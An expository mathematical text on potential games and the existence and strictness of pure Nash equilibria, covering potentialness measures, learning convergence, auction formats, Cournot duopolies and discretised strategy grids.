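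Approximate equilibria exist more often than exact ones. For any fixed ε > 0, Pradelski and Tarbush prove that a game with independent continuous payoffs has a pure ε-equilibrium with probability tending to 1 as the number of players grows. In zero-sum games, this holds only if ε is large enough. The threshold is ε = 1/2 when payoffs combine independent draws from an interval of length 1 and each player has enough strategies.

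### Measuring potential structure

Independent payoffs and a shared potential are two extremes. To study the games in between, Bichler and colleagues use the decomposition into a potential and a harmonic part. They define the potentialness of a game as

P = ‖p‖ / (‖p‖ + ‖h‖),

where p and h are the deviation gains in the two parts, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all edges. P is 1 for an exact potential game and 0 for a harmonic game. In the main example of the decomposition section, the sums of squares are 136 and 16, so P is 11.7/(11.7 + 4), or 0.74. The potential share of that game is 89%, because it uses the squares themselves. Potentialness values of 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to potential shares of 31% and 69%.

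Bichler and colleagues report these values for standard games:

| Game | Potentialness | Pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | No |
| Jordan's game, a family of variants of matching pennies | 0 to 0.5 | No |
| Shapley's game | 0.36 | No |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.94 | Yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | Yes |

In Shapley's game, each player has three strategies. The row player receives 1 if the choices match, and the column player receives 1 at three other profiles, so best replies form a cycle. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. The game's potentialness depends on its payoffs. In a common version, the players receive 2 and 1 at one matching profile, 1 and 2 at the other, and 0 elsewhere. This version passes the four-cycle test, so its potentialness is 1, not 0.94.

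### Potentialness and existence

Bichler and colleagues drew a million games for each of several settings, with between 2 and 10 players and between 2 and 24 strategies. Each payoff was independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They sorted the games in each setting into 20 bands of potentialness and calculated the share of games in each band that had a strict equilibrium. In every setting, this share rose with potentialness.

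We can prove part of this relationship for two players with two strategies each. Let μ be the average gain per edge around the square, in the direction that makes it positive. The harmonic part is μ on each of the four edges, so ‖h‖ = 2μ.

- If the game has no pure equilibrium, all four gains are positive. The sum of their squares is then less than (4μ)² = 16μ², which leaves less than 12μ² for the potential part. P is therefore below √3/(1 + √3), or about 0.634.
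- If the game has a strict equilibrium, at least one gain is negative and so differs from μ by more than μ. The other three must offset this difference, so ‖p‖² is greater than μ² + 3(μ/3)² = 4μ²/3. P is therefore above 1/(1 + √3), or about 0.366.

In a game of this size without ties, a potentialness above 0.634 guarantees a strict equilibrium, and one below 0.366 rules it out. Between these values, the game may or may not have one. In the thin-margin example from the section on payoff changes, the gains are 1, 2, −θ and 1. With θ = 0.01, the game has a strict equilibrium and a potentialness of 0.416. Changing the third gain from −0.01 to 0.01 removes the equilibrium, but potentialness falls only to 0.412.

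No such limits hold for larger games. If both players receive 0.01 instead of 0 when they both choose Pass in the earlier version of matching pennies with that extra strategy, (Pass, Pass) becomes a strict equilibrium, although the game's potentialness is only 0.004. By contrast, the driving game with likes and dislikes, in which road Y costs 2, has potentialness 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the strength of the drivers' preferences. With ε = 0.01 this is 0.99, yet the game has no pure equilibrium.

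Both examples are possible because potentialness combines the gains from all deviations in the game, while a strict equilibrium depends only on the deviations from one profile. Potentialness predicts how often strict equilibria occur in a collection of similar games, but it does not determine whether a particular large game has one. Calculating it also requires the whole payoff table, which is enough to find every strict equilibrium directly.

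### Why larger random games score lower

Bichler and colleagues found that both the average and the spread of potentialness fall as games gain players or strategies. The formulas in *Priority Coordination Games* for the squared size of the two parts explain the lower average. If n players have k strategies each and all payoffs are independent with the same variance, the expected squared size of the potential part, as a fraction of the expected total, is

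(kⁿ − 1) / (n(k − 1)kⁿ⁻¹).

This is also the potential part's share of the dimensions, leaving aside the nonstrategic part.

| Players | Strategies each | Potential share | Potentialness at that share | Probability of a strict equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 0.63 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 10 | 55% | 0.53 | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 58% | 0.54 | 77% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.33 | 63% |
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 0.13 | 63% |

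As the number of players increases, the typical potentialness approaches 0, but the probability of a strict equilibrium stays near 63%. A two-by-two game without ties cannot have a strict equilibrium if its potentialness is 0.33, but that value is ordinary for ten-player games, and most of those have a strict equilibrium. Anyone using potentialness should therefore compare games of the same size.

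### Which equilibria learning can reach

Bichler and colleagues also tested whether players who learn from experience reach an equilibrium. They used online mirror descent, in which each player starts with a mixed strategy and adjusts it every round. In round t, player i multiplies the probability of each strategy a by exp(ηₜ uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ)), where x₋ᵢ is the others' current mixture and ηₜ is the step size. The player then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

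A strict equilibrium s is asymptotically stable under this rule, meaning play that starts close enough to s stays close and converges to it. If s has margin δ and all players are near s, each strategy a of player i other than sᵢ earns at least δ/2 less than sᵢ. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of a's probability to that of sᵢ by at most exp(−ηₜδ/2). All players move closer to s, so the same bound applies in the next round.

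Bichler and colleagues cite a theorem that only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under this algorithm and the wider family it belongs to. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) describes earlier results of this kind for learning in continuous time with full information. It then studies players with partial information, whose observations are random, so stability can hold only with high probability.

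Play can still converge to an equilibrium that isn't stable. Suppose both players receive 1 if the row player chooses T and 0 if the row player chooses B, whatever the column player does. The row player learns to choose T, and the column player never changes their initial mixture. This is an equilibrium with ties. If the column player's mixture changes slightly, play settles at a different equilibrium instead of returning to the first.

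Bichler and colleagues limited their experiments on random games to those with a strict equilibrium. All players started by mixing uniformly, and each run lasted up to 2,000 rounds. A run counted as converged if no player could increase their payoff by more than a relative 10⁻⁸. Runs rarely converged when potentialness was below 0.4 and usually converged when it was above 0.6. Starting each game from 25 random mixtures gave the same overall pattern, but the share of starts that converged varied widely among games with similar potentialness.

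Whether players converge to an equilibrium depends on the learning rule as well as the game. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies games without ties that have a pure equilibrium. As these games grow, the share without best-reply cycles tends to zero, so potential games become rare. But with many players, almost all of these games have a path of best replies from every non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium. In those games, players who switch to a best reply with some probability and otherwise stay put reach an equilibrium with probability 1.

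With three players and very many strategies, only about 1.3% of the games with a pure equilibrium lack such paths. Two-player games are an exception. Mimun and colleagues show that when two players with independent payoffs take turns choosing best replies, the probability of reaching an equilibrium tends to 0 as the number of strategies for each player grows. The probability tends to 1 instead if their payoffs coincide with any fixed positive probability.

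The eight-vehicle intersection in *Priority Coordination Games* also shows why a game with low potentialness can converge. Vehicles choose priority levels, and those with higher levels go first. The harmonic part contributes one fifth of the squared gains, so the potentialness is 2/3. Every improvement path still ends at a pure equilibrium because the harmonic part never creates a cycle of profitable moves.

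### Auctions and contests

Payoffs in auctions follow from rules, so the figures for random games don't apply to them. Bichler and colleagues studied five formats in which players bid for a prize. Suppose two players both value it at 1 and can bid any multiple of 0.05 from 0 to 0.95. In the auctions, the higher bid wins and equal bids each win with probability 1/2:

| Format | Payment | Strict equilibrium | Margin |
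|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | The winner pays their own bid | Both bid 0.95 | 0.025 |
| Second-price auction | The winner pays the other bid | Both bid 0.95 | 0.025 |
| Tullock contest | Both pay their own bids, and each player's expected share of the prize is proportional to their bid | Both bid 0.25 | 0.0045 |
| War of attrition | Both pay the lower bid | None, but there are pure equilibria | – |
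| All-pay auction | Both pay their own bids | None, and no pure equilibrium | – |

When both players bid 0.95 in the first-price auction, a player who lowers their bid gives up a 50% chance of gaining 0.05. Both bidding 0.90 is also a pure equilibrium, but it is not strict, because each player's expected payoff is 0.05 whether they stay or raise their bid to 0.95. With 21 equally spaced bids over the same range, a player gains by raising their bid from the second-highest to the highest, so this equilibrium disappears. Bichler and colleagues report the same change between 20 and 21 bids.

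They found that potentialness barely changes as the spacing between bids becomes finer, so they treat it as a property of the underlying continuous game. Strict equilibria depend more on which bids are allowed. In the second-price auction above, for example, allowing a bid of 1 removes the only strict equilibrium.

The all-pay auction has the lowest potentialness of the five formats. The contest has higher potentialness than the first-price and second-price auctions, but its margin is less than a fifth of theirs, so higher potentialness doesn't mean that the equilibrium withstands larger changes in payoffs.

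Bichler and colleagues also found that the first-price and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts. With two bidders, moving from the second-price to the first-price rule changes player i's payoff by

−½|aᵢ − aⱼ| − ½aᵢ + ½aⱼ,

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the bids. The first term is common to both players, the second depends only on i's own bid, and the third doesn't affect i's incentives. The change is therefore an exact potential game and leaves the harmonic part unaltered. A similar calculation shows that the war of attrition and the all-pay auction have the same harmonic part if both players value the prize equally. But only the war of attrition has a pure equilibrium, so the harmonic part alone doesn't determine whether one exists.

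To vary potentialness, Bichler and colleagues gave the potential part weight α and the harmonic part weight 1 − α. They ran the learning algorithm from 100 random starting points for each mixture. Each format had a threshold above which learning converged, and formats with higher original potentialness had lower thresholds. The all-pay auction had the highest threshold, and it was the only one of the five formats where learning failed to converge in the original game.

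The main example of the decomposition section shows how such a threshold arises. The gains around the square are 4, 2, −10 and 4 in the potential part and 2 on every edge in the harmonic part. With weight α on the potential part and 1 − α on the harmonic part, the third gain is −10α + 2(1 − α). A strict equilibrium appears when this gain becomes negative, which happens as α rises above 1/6, where potentialness is 0.37. This threshold depends on a single deviation, so it can differ from one game to another.

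Bichler and colleagues state that the thresholds in the five formats coincide with the appearance of a strict equilibrium. The war of attrition doesn't quite fit. In its pure equilibria, one player bids the maximum and the other bids 0, but the winner would do equally well with any positive bid, so these equilibria are not strict. A learning run can still count as converged because the criterion depends only on whether a player could gain by deviating.

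Uncertainty about the other player's value can create a strict equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues gave each player a private value, with all possible values equally likely, and found that potentialness increased with the number of possible values in every format. With two or four possible values, even the all-pay auction had a pure equilibrium, where a strategy assigns a bid to each value.

For instance, suppose the possible values are 0.5 and 1, and the possible bids are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Both players bid 0 with the low value and 0.3 with the high one. A player with the high value wins with probability 3/4 and expects 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, while the next-best bid, 0.6, gives 0.4. A player with the low value expects 0.125 from bidding 0 and 0.075 from bidding 0.3. Each choice beats the alternatives by at least 0.05, so this is a strict equilibrium. The margin is 0.025 when payoffs are calculated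 before the players learn their values, because each value has probability 1/2. If both players are known to have value 1, the game with the same four bids has no pure equilibrium.

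## Games with infinitely many strategies

Firms that set quantities or prices choose from a continuum. The definitions of an exact potential and a strict equilibrium stay the same when strategy sets are infinite. The four-cycle test and the construction of a potential also stay the same, because they use only finite paths. A profile that maximises an exact potential is still a pure equilibrium. But the potential may have no maximum, improvement paths may never end, and a strict equilibrium may have no margin, since the loss from deviating can be arbitrarily small.

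### Potentials without a maximum

*Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games* (Voorneveld, 1996) gives an example in which a single player chooses a whole number x and receives x. The payoff function is itself a potential, but the game has no equilibrium because a larger number is always better.

If an exact potential P is bounded above, the game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. Some profile has a potential within ε of the least upper bound, so no player can raise P by more than ε by deviating from it. The deviator's payoff changes by the same amount as P, so it can't rise by more than ε either. For instance, a player who chooses a positive number x and receives −1/x has no best choice, but can gain at most ε by switching from any x ≥ 1/ε.

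Without an upper bound on the potential, even approximate equilibria may not exist. In an example that Voorneveld takes from Norde and Tijs, two players choose natural numbers i and j and receive i − j and j − i. The exact potential is i + j, and at every profile each player can gain as much as they like by choosing a larger number. The bounded potential must also be exact or weighted. In the one-player game where the player chooses x and receives x, arctan x is a bounded ordinal potential, but it doesn't limit the size of the gains.

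An approximate equilibrium can be very different from an exact one. *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games* (Carmona and Podczeck, 2021) describes a game in which n players each choose a number from 0 to 1, and everyone's payoff is the average of the chosen numbers. Everyone choosing 0 is a (1/n)-equilibrium, although choosing 1 is strictly dominant for every player.

### Compact sets and continuity

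A continuous function on a compact set (in Euclidean space, a closed and bounded set) has a maximum. If all payoffs are continuous, so is any exact potential, because it can be written as a sum of payoff differences. Every exact potential game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs therefore has a pure equilibrium.

Upper semicontinuity is enough for the potential to have a maximum. It lets the potential jump up at a point but not down. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean note that upward jumps are natural when a project needs a minimum investment to pay off fully. A downward jump can rule out a maximum. Suppose a player chooses a number from 0 to 1 and receives that number, except that choosing 1 gives 0. There is no best choice because the payoff rises toward 1 but drops to 0 there.

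If the strategy sets are compact metric spaces and the potential is upper semicontinuous, some maximiser of the potential is trembling-hand perfect, as in finite games. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean show that a potential that merely has a maximum does not guarantee this. In their counterexample, player 1 chooses 1 or one of the numbers 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, …, and player 2 chooses any number from 0 to 1. If player 2 chooses 0, both receive player 1's number. Otherwise, both receive 0 if player 1 chose 1, and 1/2 if not. The only equilibrium is (1, 0). It is strict, so in a finite game it would be perfect. But if player 2 sometimes chooses a positive number by mistake, player 1 does better with a number just below 1 than with 1, and for any number below 1, another closer to 1 is better. Player 1 then has no best reply, so the game with mistakes has no equilibrium.

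Ordinal potentials can lack a maximum even when payoffs are continuous. In Voorneveld's example, two players choose x and y from 0 to 1 and receive

xy⁶/(x² + y²)³ and x⁶y/(x² + y²)³,

or 0 each at (0, 0). The function xy/(x² + y²)³, with value 0 at (0, 0), is an ordinal potential. From (1, 1), the players can take turns halving their numbers forever, and the player who moves gains every time. Any ordinal potential rises along this path, and Voorneveld shows that none has a maximum anywhere. The game still has one pure equilibrium, (0, 0), but it isn't strict, and every ordinal potential is at its lowest there.

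If only one player has infinitely many strategies, a generalized ordinal potential is enough. Voorneveld proves that a pure equilibrium exists if that player's strategy set is compact and their payoff is upper semicontinuous in their own strategy. We can prove this by reducing the game to a finite one:

1. For each of the finitely many combinations of the others' strategies, pick one best reply for the infinite player.
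2. Restrict that player to these best replies. The restricted game is finite and has the same potential, so it has a pure equilibrium.
3. The restricted set contains a best reply to whatever the others play at that equilibrium. The infinite player therefore can't gain by leaving the set, and the profile is an equilibrium of the full game.

Without compactness and semicontinuity, the same argument with approximate best replies gives Voorneveld's weaker result. For every ε > 0 and every number k, there is a profile at which each player either can gain at most ε by changing strategy or already receives at least k.

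### A Cournot duopoly

In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂ of the same good. Let the price be 12 − q₁ − q₂, with no costs, and let each firm sell between 0 and 6 units, so that the price is never negative. Firm 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), and firm 2's profit has the same form. An exact potential is

P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

The difference between P and firm 1's profit is 12q₂ − q₂², which doesn't depend on q₁. Writing a = q₁ − 4 and b = q₂ − 4 gives

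P = 48 − (a² + ab + b²).

The expression in brackets is positive unless a and b are both 0, so the only maximum is at four units each, where each firm earns 16. A firm that deviates to q earns q(8 − q) = 16 − (q − 4)². It loses (q − 4)², which is positive for every q other than 4, so the equilibrium is strict. But the loss is only 0.01 at q = 3.9 and 0.0001 at q = 3.99. The losses have no positive lower bound, so the margin is zero.

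A firm's best reply to its rival's choice q is 6 − q/2. If firm 2 starts at 0 and the firms take turns, they choose 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75 and so on. Each choice is half as far from 4 as the one before, so the path never ends. If firms move only when they can gain at least ε, the path must end, because each move raises the potential P by at least ε and P can't exceed 48.

### What a small payoff change can do

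Without a margin, the test from the section on payoff changes cannot guarantee that an equilibrium survives a small change in payoffs. Suppose firm 1 receives a subsidy of 0.03 per unit. Its profit changes by at most 0.18, but it now gains by selling slightly more than 4. In the new equilibrium, firm 1 sells 4.02 and firm 2 sells 3.99. The game still has an exact potential, and a smaller subsidy would also move the equilibrium.

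Another small change to firm 1's profit removes every pure equilibrium. The change adds 2A(A + B), where A and B are a and b limited to the range from −h to h for some small h > 0, so A = h whenever a is above h. It is continuous and at most 4h² in size, or 0.01 if h = 0.05.

- When both quantities are within h of 4, firm 1's profit changes from 16 − 4b − a² − ab to 16 − 4b + a² + ab. The valley in this new profit function makes firm 1 choose 4 + h if firm 2 sells more than 4, and 4 − h if firm 2 sells less. If firm 2 sells exactly 4, firm 1 is indifferent between these two quantities.
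- Firm 2 still wants to sell less than 4 when firm 1 sells more than 4, and more when firm 1 sells less. The firms therefore chase each other as in matching pennies.
- If firm 2 plays a best reply that is more than h from 4, firm 1 must be more than 2h from 4, and it gains by moving closer.

If the payoffs change only slightly, any equilibrium of the new game is still close to the original one. In the original game, if a firm can gain at most ε by changing its quantity, that quantity is within √ε of its best reply. If this holds for both firms, both quantities are within 2√ε of 4. If no payoff changes by more than e, then at any equilibrium of the new game each firm could gain at most 2e in the original game, so both quantities are within 2√(2e) of 4. For e = 0.00125, this distance is 0.1.

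A small change can also remove strictness without moving the equilibrium. In an example from Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean, two players choose numbers from −1 to 1 and both receive −(x² + y²). Replacing this payoff with 0 wherever both numbers are within 1/n of zero changes it by at most 2/n², but creates infinitely many maximisers. The set of infinite potential games with a unique maximiser is therefore not open, although it is dense. For finite potential games, the corresponding set is both open and dense.

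### Measuring distance by payoff gradients

Lotidis and colleagues look for equilibria that stay in exactly the same place after any small change to the game. No equilibrium does this if "small" means only that payoffs change little, even when deviating immediately lowers the player's payoff at a nonzero rate. Suppose a player chooses x from 0 to 1 and receives −x. The best choice is x = 0, where the payoff has slope −1. Subtracting ε·exp(−2x/ε) changes the payoff by at most ε but makes the slope at 0 equal to +1, so the player gains by moving away from 0.

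The change is small but steep. Lotidis and colleagues therefore compare the players' payoff gradients, the rates at which each player's payoff changes with their own strategy. The distance between two games is the largest difference between the games' gradients at any profile. Like the maximum pairwise difference, this distance ignores nonstrategic terms, but it compares gains per unit moved instead of total gains. The change above has a gradient distance of 2 however small ε is.

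Suppose strategy sets are compact and convex, and "equilibrium" means a local one, where no player can gain by a sufficiently small deviation. An equilibrium is strategically robust if it remains an equilibrium of every game within some positive gradient distance. A theorem states that this holds exactly when, for some m > 0, payoffs fall at a rate of at least m in every direction the players can move. This can happen only at a corner of the strategy sets, because at any other point some player can move both ways along a line, and that player's payoff can't fall at a positive rate in both directions.

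The equilibrium of the duopoly is not robust, because each firm's profit has zero slope at 4. If each firm can produce at most 3 units, both firms produce 3 at the equilibrium. A firm that cuts its output to q then loses (3 − q)(6 − q), which is at least 3 for each unit cut. The equilibrium therefore survives any change that alters the slope of each firm's profit by less than 3 everywhere, such as a production cost of less than 3 per unit. The equilibrium still has no margin, because a tiny cut in output reduces profit very little. With a capacity of exactly 4, the equilibrium would be at a corner but would not be robust, because the slope there would be zero.

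Lotidis and colleagues report that several classes of games have robust equilibria in all but a measure-zero set of cases. One such class is Cournot markets in which firms have little or no influence on the price. If the price is fixed, a firm's profit rises or falls in proportion to its output, so the firm sells either nothing or as much as it can.

Strict equilibria of finite games are also robust when we treat the players' probabilities as their strategies, because a player who moves probability q away from the equilibrium strategy lowers that player's payoff by at least q times the margin.

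The same condition matters for learning. Lotidis and colleagues study players who add up noisy estimates of their payoff gradients and choose the strategy with the highest accumulated score minus a penalty function. If the players start close enough to a robust equilibrium and take small enough steps, they converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired, whatever penalty function they use. For other equilibria, convergence can depend on the penalty. For example, a single player who chooses x from 0 to 1 and receives −¾x^(4/3) has a strict equilibrium at 0, where the payoff's slope is zero. The probability that play converges to this equilibrium is 0 with the penalty x log x and 1 with the penalty −2√x.

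### Generic absence of pure equilibria

Almost every finite potential game has a strict equilibrium, but among continuous games in general, a typical game can lack even a pure equilibrium. *Pure strategy Nash equilibria with continuous objectives* (1985) shows that, for fixed strategy spaces, the games without a pure equilibrium form an open and dense set, in natural topologies, among all games with continuous payoffs. Le Breton (1987), in *On the generic nonexistence of pure strategy nash equilibria in continuous games*, also shows that pure equilibria fail to exist on an open and dense subset of games.

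A game can lack a pure equilibrium and still lack one after small changes to its payoffs. Suppose two players choose x and y from −1 to 1 and receive xy + x² and −xy + y². The most they can gain by changing strategy alone is |y| + 1 − xy − x² for the first player and |x| + 1 + xy − y² for the second. These gains add up to at least 2, because |x| ≥ x² and |y| ≥ y², so at every profile some player can gain at least 1. If every payoff changes by less than 0.5, some player can still gain at every profile. Density means that games without a pure equilibrium also lie arbitrarily close to games that have one, as the altered duopoly did.

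This is consistent with the existence theorem for potential games, because the exceptional set includes games with a continuous exact potential on compact strategy sets. It also includes games with compact convex strategy sets in which each player's payoff is continuous and concave in their own strategy. The second change to the duopoly removed both the potential and this concavity.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as a nearby game. With capacities of 3, every game within a small enough gradient distance of the duopoly has an equilibrium at (3, 3), so games without one are not dense under that distance. Carmona and Podczeck prove generic existence for another class of games, in which many players have twice continuously differentiable payoffs that depend on their own action and a few statistics of the others' actions, such as the mean. They also assume that best replies are never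 on the boundary of the action set. Under these assumptions, they show that for an open and dense set of games with a continuum of players, every sufficiently similar game with enough players has a strict pure equilibrium.

### Replacing a continuum with a grid

A computer analysis often replaces a continuum with evenly spaced values. The resulting finite game inherits the exact potential and so has a pure equilibrium, but the number and strictness of its equilibria can depend on the grid. Here are the results for the duopoly when quantities must be multiples of a fixed step:

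| Step | Pure equilibria | Strict ones | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | (3.2, 4.8), (4.8, 3.2) | Both | 1.28 |
| 1 | (4, 4), (3, 5), (5, 3) | (4, 4) | 1 |
| 0.7 | (4.2, 4.2) | (4.2, 4.2) | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | (3.9, 3.9), (3.9, 4.2), (4.2, 3.9) | None | – |
| 0.1 | (4, 4), (3.9, 4.1), (4.1, 3.9) | (4, 4) | 0.01 |

The strict equilibria depend on where 4 falls between the grid points. If the nearest point is less than a third of a step away, the only strict equilibrium has both firms at that point. If it is more than a third of a step away, there are two strict equilibria, with one firm on each side of 4. At exactly a third, there are three equilibria, but none is strict because each involves a tie. With a step of 0.3, for example, a firm facing 3.9 earns 16.38 from either 3.9 or 4.2. Making the grid finer can therefore remove a strict equilibrium.

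All these equilibria approach (4, 4) as the step shrinks. In general, if payoffs are continuous and strategy sets are compact, any limit of pure equilibria on ever finer grids is a pure equilibrium of the continuous game. If a deviation were profitable at the limit, a nearby deviation on a fine enough grid would be profitable too. But the grids may have no pure equilibria. *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria* (Athey, 2001) gives a condition that guarantees them in games where players have private information, or types. The condition is that when every opponent's action never falls as their type rises, the player's best reply also never falls as their own type rises. Under this condition, every game with finitely many actions has a pure equilibrium, and if payoffs are continuous, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a pure equilibrium of the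 continuous game.

When payoffs are discontinuous, the limit of equilibria on finer and finer grids may not be an equilibrium. Suppose a single player chooses a number from 0 to 1 and receives that number as the payoff, except that choosing 1 gives 0. On a grid with step 1/n, the best choice is 1 − 1/n, and it is strict with margin 1/n. These choices converge to 1, which gives the lowest payoff. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, argue that passing to the limit can erase distinctions that affect payoffs, such as the one between 1 and numbers just below it. They preserve these distinctions with finitely additive mixed strategies, whose probabilities must add up over finitely many disjoint sets but not necessarily over infinitely many. Such a strategy can give probability 1 to the numbers strictly between x and 1, for every x below 1, so this player's payoff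 is 1. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in these strategies, but not necessarily a pure one.

The rate at which the margin shrinks as the grid gets finer gives some information about the continuous game. On grids with step g that contain 4, the duopoly's margin at (4, 4) is g², so halving the step divides the margin by four. When capacity is 3 and the grid contains 3, the margin at (3, 3) is g(3 + g), so halving a small step roughly halves the margin. This margin divided by the step is 3 + g, which approaches 3 as the step shrinks, and 3 is the slope that makes the equilibrium robust.
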